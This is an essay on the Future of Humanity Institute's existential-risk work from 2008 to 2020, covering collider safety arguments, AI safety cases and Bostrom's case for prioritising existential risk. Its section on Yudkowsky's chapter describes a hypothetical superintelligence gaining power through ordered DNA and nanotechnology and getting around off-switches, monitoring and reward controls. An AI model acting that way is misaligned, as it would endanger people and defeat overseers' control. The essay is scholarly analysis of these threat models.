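# The Future of Humanity Institute's Main Writings on Existential Risk, from Global Catastrophic Risks (2008) to The Precipice (2020)

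## The idea of existential risk and the 2008 volume Global Catastrophic Risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. The wider category of global catastrophic risk covers any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The Black Death and the two world wars were global catastrophes. No existential catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to study.

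Much of the early academic work on these risks came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was part of Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy and operated from 2005 to 2024. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* website listed the subject as one of the institute's four linked research programmes. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute. Anders Sandberg, who came from computational neuroscience, and Toby Ord, an Australian moral philosopher, did much of the work with him. Four publications did the most to shape the field: the edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the paper "Probing the Improbable", Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) and Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). AI is the subject of one of the 22 chapters in the 2008 volume, while *The Precipice* ranks it first among the risks.

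All of this work uses two concepts from decision theory, credence and expected value. A credence is a probability that expresses a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence, rather than a measured frequency. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as a thousand expected deaths.

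### Bostrom's definition of 2002

The term "existential risk" is older than the institute. In *Existential Risks*, published while he was at Yale, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are the global and terminal ones, in which a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

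The second half of that definition covers outcomes that humanity survives but never recovers from. On Bostrom's account, a repressive world government that never fell could be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years would be horrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover.

Bostrom sets these risks apart because people have learned to handle danger by trial and error, and an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the first error. He dates the first human-made example to 1945, when some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that the test explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Although it could not have done so, Bostrom counts it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. From the start, then, he is talking about credences, or how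 likely people think an outcome is given their evidence.

Bostrom already included AI in this paper's list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, which he ranked roughly by probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and someone switches it off third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus. His example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he offered this as a subjective opinion, with no end date and no calculation behind it.

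### The volume and its case for breadth

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), the book that made the study of these risks a field, began in Oxford in 2004 as a project of Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Belgrade observatory. Its chapters, by some 25 contributors, are arranged in four parts. The background part covers the long-term fate of the universe, human evolution, apocalyptic belief, cognitive bias, insurance and public policy. The part on risks from nature covers super-volcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. The part on unintended consequences covers climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments and social collapse, and the part on hostile acts covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government. The editors admit that the sorting is often arbitrary. For instance, they put pandemics under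 unintended consequences because germs spread along routes that people opened.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* defines a global catastrophe only loosely. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or caused 10 billion dollars of damage would not count, while one that killed 10 million people or caused 10 trillion dollars of damage would, even if part of the world escaped untouched. The editors see no need for a cut-off between these levels.

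The editors also redrew Bostrom's grid as a diagram with scope on one axis and intensity on the other. Scope now runs from personal through local and global to "trans-generational", which includes everyone who could exist in the future. Intensity runs from imperceptible (the loss of one hair) through endurable to terminal. Global catastrophic risks fill the four boxes in the upper right, with existential risks in the extreme corner. Dotted extensions add "cosmic" scope, meaning the loss of any future intelligence in the reachable universe, and "hellish" intensity, for conditions worse than death. With the trans-generational row added, how bad an existential risk is depends on how much weight future people deserve. The editors acknowledge that this is a disputed question in ethics and do not try to settle it.

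Bostrom and Ćirković ask whether risks this varied belong in one book, or whether theirs is as ill-conceived as a volume on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. Their best answer is that different risks can do harm in the same way. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere and cool the climate, so a larger stockpile of food would help against any of them. Many disasters would also do most of their harm by breaking down social order. Another reason to study the risks together is that anyone with a limited budget has to compare them, which is impossible if each has its own specialists who never meet. The risks also need to be considered together because a precaution against one may make another worse.

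The case for including speculative risks is more contentious. Scientists can count the craters left by asteroids, but they have no comparable record for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon or a lasting world dictatorship. The editors call it "misplaced scientism" to study only risks with good data, because that would mean ignoring many of the largest ones. They argue that someone who does not know whether a cave contains a lion has good reason to stay out, even though it may be empty. By the same reasoning, they include the risk that a particle collider might destroy the planet, which most experts believe to be zero. This is a sound argument against ignoring a risk for lack of data, but it does not provide a way to compare a guess about one danger with a measurement of another, which is necessary to rank the whole list.

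### Yudkowsky's chapter on AI

The editors introduced the AI chapter by saying that AI was arguably "the main challenge" to humanity's future in the long term, though it was not an ongoing or imminent risk and was a more controversial worry than disease. They gave the chapter to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who had co-founded a small institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on the problem. Yudkowsky (2008) called his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk" because he thought that a well-made superintelligence could remove most other dangers.

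Yudkowsky gives no probability. AI has no actuarial statistics like those for asteroids, and no well-confirmed theory puts an upper limit on the danger. He finds this lack of evidence more worrying. He makes his case through a series of connected arguments, some considerably stronger than others.

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" begins with psychology. If a biological adaptation needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. Complex adaptations must therefore be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species, and humans, despite their surface differences, share the same mental equipment. They predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. The habit persists even against people's stated beliefs. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil studied people who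 firmly believed that God can be in many places at once. When these people retold stories about God, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about an all-seeing computer called Uncomp and made the same mistake, though less strongly.

This part has evidence behind it, but it is a warning about forecasts in general and counts against gloomy ones as much as cheerful ones. Yudkowsky accepts this, and objects both to predictions of marching robot armies and to predictions that AI will cure cancer. He calls the underlying error the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone who commits it reasons that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city, without showing that the superintelligence would have a motive to do so.

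Yudkowsky proposes thinking of a nonhuman mind as an "optimization process", a system that hits small targets among a vast number of possibilities. An observer might know an AI's target without knowing its moves, just as a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up. The range of possible targets is huge. On Yudkowsky's map of all possible minds, humanity is a tiny dot, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

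The map of possible designs supports the claim that an AI *need* not care about people, but it doesn't show which designs engineers will choose, and they do not choose at random. Yudkowsky concludes that the burden of proof falls on the builders. A civil engineer chooses a particular bridge design and shows that it will carry the load, rather than arguing that bridges in general tend to stay up. He thinks builders of a powerful AI should meet the same standard, and that a vague expectation that it will be friendly does not meet it. That seems right as a rule for builders, but it leaves open how likely they are to fail.

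Yudkowsky describes two kinds of failure. In one, philosophical failure, the programmers build what they intended, but it turns out to be the wrong thing. His example is an AI instructed to bring about communism, or anyone's favourite political system. The early communists sincerely expected communism to make people happier, but they were wrong about the facts. An AI with communism itself as its goal could never correct that mistake, because its makers would have left out the happiness that communism was meant to bring.

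In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky tells of army researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It performed perfectly on the pictures they had held back for testing, then failed at the Pentagon. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. He concedes in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, though such failures are a real concern with neural networks.

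Yudkowsky then uses the tank story to criticize an actual proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested that intelligent machines should learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and take it as their basic motive. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence with this motive might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces once it could rearrange matter. While the machine was weak, it could have obtained only real smiles, so every test would have gone well. Hibbard replied that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns from rewards, and that in his design human agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Their dispute depends on whether people could still correct the machine after it had surpassed them. A technical failure would be a catastrophe only if they could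 not, and otherwise an expensive but familiar problem.

Yudkowsky thinks that they could not, because an AI that is good at designing AI could rewrite itself, and the improved version would be even better at rewriting itself. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. To show how slow progress might suddenly become fast, Yudkowsky retells the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942.

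The important quantity is *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If *k* is 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in all (the sum 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*)) and the reaction dies away. If *k* is 1.0006, as it was in Fermi's reactor, the sum has no limit. Each generation of neutrons took roughly a tenth of a second, so there were 1,200 generations in two minutes, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. The intensity therefore doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough for Fermi to control. This slow pace depended on the small fraction of neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, that emerge some seconds late. If the chain reaction had not needed them, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

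In the analogy with AI, *k* stands for the number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. The physicists had added uranium and graphite steadily, layer by layer, and a tiny step took them from a reaction that died out to one that grew. Yudkowsky infers that years of slow AI research would not show how fast the finished system would be.

The reactor analogy is an excellent illustration of how a threshold works, but in applying it to AI Yudkowsky assumes the main point, that *k* would pass 1 and stay there. Each fission in a reactor is much like the one before, whereas in research the easy discoveries may come first, and then *k* would fall as the machine improved. Yudkowsky also cites human evolution, in which a brain only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's took the species from caves to skyscrapers. But he admits that he cannot calculate the answer, and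 he gives three reasons for planning around very large jumps. Two concern prudence: large jumps are the safer thing to assume, and assuming them discourages people from building what they do not understand. The third is that he finds them probable. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the volume's chapter on social collapse, did not find them probable, and the two debated the question at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

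The step from a very intelligent machine to a very powerful one also rests on conjecture. Yudkowsky describes an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders DNA by e-mail from a commercial laboratory and persuades or pays someone to mix the vials. It then uses the resulting proteins to develop nanotechnology in stages, perhaps within a week. He presents this as one imaginable route and says that a smarter mind would find better ones. The AI need not be malicious. It "neither hates you, nor loves you", but human bodies contain atoms that it could use for something else.

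If all this holds, the first AI to cross the threshold determines the outcome, and its makers get one attempt. Yudkowsky proposes "Friendly AI", his name for both a field of technique and what it would produce, an AI with chosen motives that stay the same however often it rewrites itself. He rules out relying on an off-switch, monitoring or control of the machine's rewards, since a smarter system could get around any of them. He has a good reply to the objection that an AI free to change its own code would throw off its constraints. A person who does not want to kill would refuse a pill that made killing enjoyable, and an AI with good goals would likewise have reason to keep them. He also suggests that the AI might prove each change correct, as engineers do with computer chip designs, to avoid corrupting its goals by accident.

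In 2008, Friendly AI was a research programme with a list of requirements but no design. Yudkowsky thought neural networks were a poor foundation for it because their users cannot see how they reach decisions, and he feared a future in which all the powerful, mature methods were of the wrong kind. Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems. In 2025 he and Nate Soares restated the case far more starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone and that governments should agree to stop its development. In 2008 he had dismissed plans that need everyone's cooperation as unworkable and put his hopes in a small, well-funded team.

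### Two readings from outside the argument

Well before the volume turns to AI, a chapter by the sociologist James Hughes gives readers a reason to be suspicious of claims about it. The chapter is about millennialism, the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it. Hughes traces this pattern through Christian, Buddhist and Marxist movements and finds it among believers in a technological "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human understanding. He lists four distortions to watch for: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism, and the messianic belief that one group or project has a special role in saving the world.

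Yudkowsky's chapter is easy to compare to religious prophecy. It ends with a choice between "becoming smarter or becoming extinct", and in the plan he favours, a few people get one thing right before anyone else gets it wrong. But the chapter is not fatalistic, and a resemblance to prophecy does not make a claim false. Hughes says he is not judging the evidence for particular catastrophes. He even credits millennial anxiety with some good results, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that governments and firms spent fixing date errors in software before the year 2000. His chapter is a reason to check the steps in Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement with special care, but it does not show whether they are right.

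Seth Baum, then a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks* warmly in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He agreed that the risks must be studied together to learn which are most pressing. He was particularly glad of the chapters on "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support. But he found some chapters more authoritative than others, and regretted that the book had nothing on biodiversity loss or on formal methods for collecting expert opinion. On AI, he summarized Yudkowsky's conclusion and added only that the likelihood was very hard to estimate.

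### The conference poll of July 2008

In the same month that the book came out, FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, from 17 to 20 July 2008. The organizers handed out an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers, including the following.

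| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI thus tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, at 5%. Participants' estimate for a natural pandemic was a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths, but their estimate for AI was the same for both. This suggests that many of them pictured a disaster much like Yudkowsky's, with few possible outcomes between a contained accident and human extinction.

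The 19% figure has been quoted for years, but it is very weak evidence. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, where Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people responded or how many of them knew anything about AI. They advise taking the results "with a grain of salt" and mention several biases that may have affected them, including the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. They also left blank answers out of the medians, although some blanks may have meant zero.

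## How far to trust a very small probability: Probing the Improbable, 2008–2010

The people who answered the 2008 poll were guessing, but for a few dangers scientists had published careful calculations with very small results. At the same conference, three FHI researchers gave a talk on how much reassurance those results should give. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) imagines a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That number holds only if the report's argument is sound. The report might rely on a false theory or contain an arithmetic error, and the chance of such a mistake is probably far greater than one in a billion. The *Journal of Risk Research* published the final version in 2010, and Bostrom adopted the point in his 2013 paper.

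### The formula

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. A vertical bar means "given that" and ¬ means "not". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The formula follows from the axioms of probability. The report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues fill in the rest with round numbers, assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. A sound argument then contributes about one in a billion, and a flawed one contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even if a report concludes that catastrophe is impossible, that only sets P(X|A) to zero and leaves the risk from a flawed argument unchanged.

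The example depends heavily on the value of P(X|¬A), for which it gives no evidence. If this value were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, and the report's estimate would have been nearly right.

### How arguments fail

Risk analysts usually separate doubt about a model from doubt about its inputs. Ord and colleagues found this too crude because it leaves out false background theories and simple mistakes. They divide an assessment into theory, model and calculation. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies that seem to matter, and calculates their paths. If A means that the whole argument is sound, T and M that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T)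 × P(C). A theory can be adequate without being strictly true, as Newton's mechanics is for many purposes, though not for describing an electron in an atom.

Each part has failed in a well-known case. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones.

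To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues used error rates from medicine. Journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in the biomedical database MEDLINE. A statistical model suggested that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if they all scrutinized papers as closely as the top journals do. For arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues used hospital drug charts, where 1–2% of entries contain a dosing error even though lives depend on them. Because risk analysts have more time to check their work, they assumed one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

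These proxies could be too low, because many flawed papers are never retracted, or too high, because many flaws don't change a paper's conclusion. A physics paper that critics have scrutinized for one safety question also differs from a typical biomedical article. One in a thousand seems a reasonable guess, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

### The collider at Brookhaven

The test case was particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, near New York, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract atomic nuclei and convert them into the same kind of matter, until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

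Physicists usually answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified a weakness in this argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray striking the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and almost certainly break apart, whereas RHIC's head-on collisions might produce one slow enough to survive.

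Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would gather in the gas that forms stars and later blow the stars up. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to one in 10 billion billion per collision. RHIC would produce 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk was at most two in a billion a year. They concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

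In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that they had misread their own result. Their limit of two in a billion a year adds up to certainty after 500 million years, so the calculation did not rule out that a run of that length would destroy the Earth. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved a machine certain to kill 120 people. He added that an upper limit is not an estimate, and that the true risk could well be zero.

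In Brookhaven's own safety report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, four physicists at first wrote that a limit of roughly one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent's criticism.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument of Dar and his co-authors. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times Dar and colleagues' limit on the chance of disaster. The comparison is a little unfair, because an error in the argument would not necessarily mean a disaster, and the argument used pessimistic assumptions, so the limit would still hold despite some mistakes. Even so, the risk from a flaw would exceed the limit unless the chance of disaster given a flaw was below about one in 1.5 million.

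In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified a flaw in the wider case for safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. Even if some cosmic process destroyed the average region of space every 10,000 years, the few survivors would still look back on an unbroken past. The problem affects Dar and colleagues' supernova count much less, because people on Earth could see distant stars explode.

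To repair the argument, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed some 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Assuming that the dangerous collisions occur in nature at least a thousand times as often as in a collider, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues stress that RHIC had by then been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

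Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was also flawed. In December 2005, Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* showed that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a young planet and an old one are equally likely to survive any given span, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about that rate. Inferring the rate from that date works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming, such as the collapse of space into a lower energy state. Tegmark and Bostrom's extended version, which thanks Kent and others for spotting loopholes, uses the formation date only for that case and relies on surviving planets and old stars for the rest. Ord and colleagues cite the correction but not Kent's reply, which would have served their purpose even better.

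### The Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 the worry had shifted to whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might create a black hole. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several arguments against the danger, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. One that did not evaporate could be dangerous at the LHC but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if it lost its electric charge quickly, and known physics suggests that a hole unable to evaporate could not lose its charge either. If it somehow could, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar holes would long ago have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings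 and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Ord and colleagues admired this design because each argument covers part of the doubt left by the previous one. If three arguments each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the arguments may not be independent. Kent had already warned, in the RHIC case, that limits based on observation rest on theoretical assumptions, so one wrong theory could invalidate both kinds of argument. If all three arguments depended on an assumption with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, combining them could not reduce the doubt below one in 10,000.

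"Probing the Improbable" then worked backwards from an acceptable loss. The end of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, not counting future generations. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must not exceed 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million, and P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) must stay below that. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%.

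Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word. They had shown that nobody had justified the figure, but not that the real one was higher.

### Objections and replies

Ord and colleagues write that doubt about an argument tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty. They accept that, in general, doubt is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it.

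Another worry is that the method forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Probing the Improbable* replies that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, and the expected losses cancel. Physicists had, however, described mechanisms for disaster involving strangelets and black holes. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, draws a similar line against a physicist who told *The New York Times* that the LHC had a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat people. Johnson says the LHC's critics were relying on a particular theory about this machine, not on the general truth that quantum mechanics allows almost anything. For a collider, though, the calculation should also include the possible benefits. Kent grants that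 its discoveries have some small chance of saving a great many lives.

"Probing the Improbable" acknowledges that its method also applies to its own argument. If there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure.

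### What to assume if the argument fails

None of these replies supplies a value for P(X|¬A), and the authors concede that people have very little idea what it should be. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) proposes falling back on whatever one would have believed without the argument. If a model gives a candidate a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning and the model is broken, the candidate's chance returns to roughly 50%. In a fair-looking lottery with a billion players, any given player's chance stays at one in a billion, because a mistake about the rules gives no reason to favour that player. So an argument one trusts only 99% can lower a risk estimate by a factor of a hundred at most, however small the probability it gives.

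This rule is sensible, but it depends on a prior probability, and there is no agreed prior for a new machine destroying the Earth. The LHC's years of operation don't settle the matter either. A one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have passed without incident, and if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would be around to record it.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson had earlier proposed that a court asked to stop the LHC could proceed without the missing number by examining how the safety case came about, including the age of the theory, the complexity of the argument and the career interests of the experts. He used the retraction rate from *Probing the Improbable* as a possible lower bound on the chance of error, but acknowledged that CERN could fairly object that its paper had received more scrutiny than most.

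He also compiled a history of the safety case. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make black holes, and in 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might. In 2003 CERN relied on the argument that any black holes would evaporate, and a year later a leading expert questioned it. These two setbacks in five years are more relevant to estimating P(¬A) than retractions in medicine are. But neither revealed a danger, which is some reason to keep P(X|¬A) low.

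Johnson's later chapter is less careful with the numbers. It suggests a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance that the LHC assessment is wrong. It bases the higher figure on statistical errors in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which Ord and colleagues had attributed largely to rounding and copying mistakes.

### What the method means for AI

The correction is large only when the original estimate is tiny. Ord and colleagues note that adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. The method therefore matters for claims that an AI system is almost certainly safe, but hardly at all for an estimate like the one in ten that Ord gave for AI in 2020. This comparison assumes that the argument is unlikely to be flawed, and some arguments about AI are much less reliable than that. Someone who thinks an argument for a 10% risk has an even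 chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it is flawed, should estimate 5.5%.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies the point to people who dismiss the danger from AI. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He then asks whether these people have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. This puts a heavy burden of proof on them, but it does not show how large the risk is.

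More recent work concerns safety cases, in which a developer gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists, as one standard form, the argument that a system's estimated remaining risk is tolerable. Such an estimate is a P(X|A), which assumes the argument behind it is sound, so the soundness of that argument needs a separate judgment.

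*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) makes that separation, using a method from safety engineering. It examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components. If these are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such confidence, and the claim is only a small part of a much larger argument.

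Even 95% confidence in an argument would be far too little for a catastrophic risk. If the argument has a one-in-20 chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe given failure would have to be under one in 50,000 to keep the total risk below one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest combining a firm judgment about 99% of the case with a conservative one about the remaining 1%. But the most conservative judgment, that failure means disaster, would leave a risk of 1%. Barrett and colleagues see more promise in supporting a claim with several different arguments, much as Giddings and Mangano did. Barrett and colleagues note, however, that the safeguards in their own example might share a budget and a team, and so could fail together.

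## Why Bostrom put existential risk first: the 2013 Global Policy paper

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) concluded that anyone who wants to benefit humanity as a whole should normally put reducing existential risk ahead of other goals, because so many people might live in the future if humanity survives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had left those future people out when they worked out how safe a particle collider should be, counting the end of the Earth as 6.5 billion deaths.

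Bostrom reports that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%. His support for this range is thin. He cites the informal poll from the 2008 conference and the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or 9.5% over a century, to decide how much to discount future costs. Bostrom admits that the most reasonable estimate might be much higher or lower, and he rests his case mainly on how much humanity stands to lose.

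### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom works with a simplified moral theory and does not try to settle which theory is right. He assumes that most lives have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally regardless of when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. The last assumption matters most, because someone who thinks that morality concerns only people who exist anyway, and that never being born wrongs nobody, would count far fewer lives.

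Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he believed most people see it the other way around. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so the deaths of the last 1% would also prevent almost all of the history humanity could have.

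Bostrom estimates the size of that loss. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10¹⁶ people (10 million billion) could live. His larger estimate assumes that future minds will run on computers powered by the stars. He supposes that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, so each star could power 10²⁵ minds at once. All the stars within reach could together support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

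Bostrom then values a small reduction in risk by multiplying it by the number of lives at stake. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. He assumes only a 1% chance that the larger estimate is right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, should be worth 10³⁰ lives, but he gives the figure as a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10²⁰. This understates the result by a factor of ten billion but does not affect his conclusion.

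### Maxipok

Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from these sums. The rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and says it is not an absolute principle, because morality has other ends too.

Maxipok, which calls for making extinction less likely, is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. Even now, a collapse of empty space into a lower energy state might be spreading towards the Earth from a distant galaxy. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do, so under maximin they should choose whatever would be best if extinction were coming, which Bostrom says means everyone ought to start partying.

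He also explains why societies would neglect this work even if they accepted the argument. Safety from extinction is a public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Even a world government would get only the benefit to people now alive, and future generations, who would receive the rest, have no way to pay for it.

### Technological maturity and the four classes

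Bostrom classifies existential catastrophes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could settle other star systems, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | A nuclear war kills everyone |
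| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A global regime blocks new technology and uses surveillance to stay in power forever |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that permanently wastes most of its potential | Machines without consciousness replace people |
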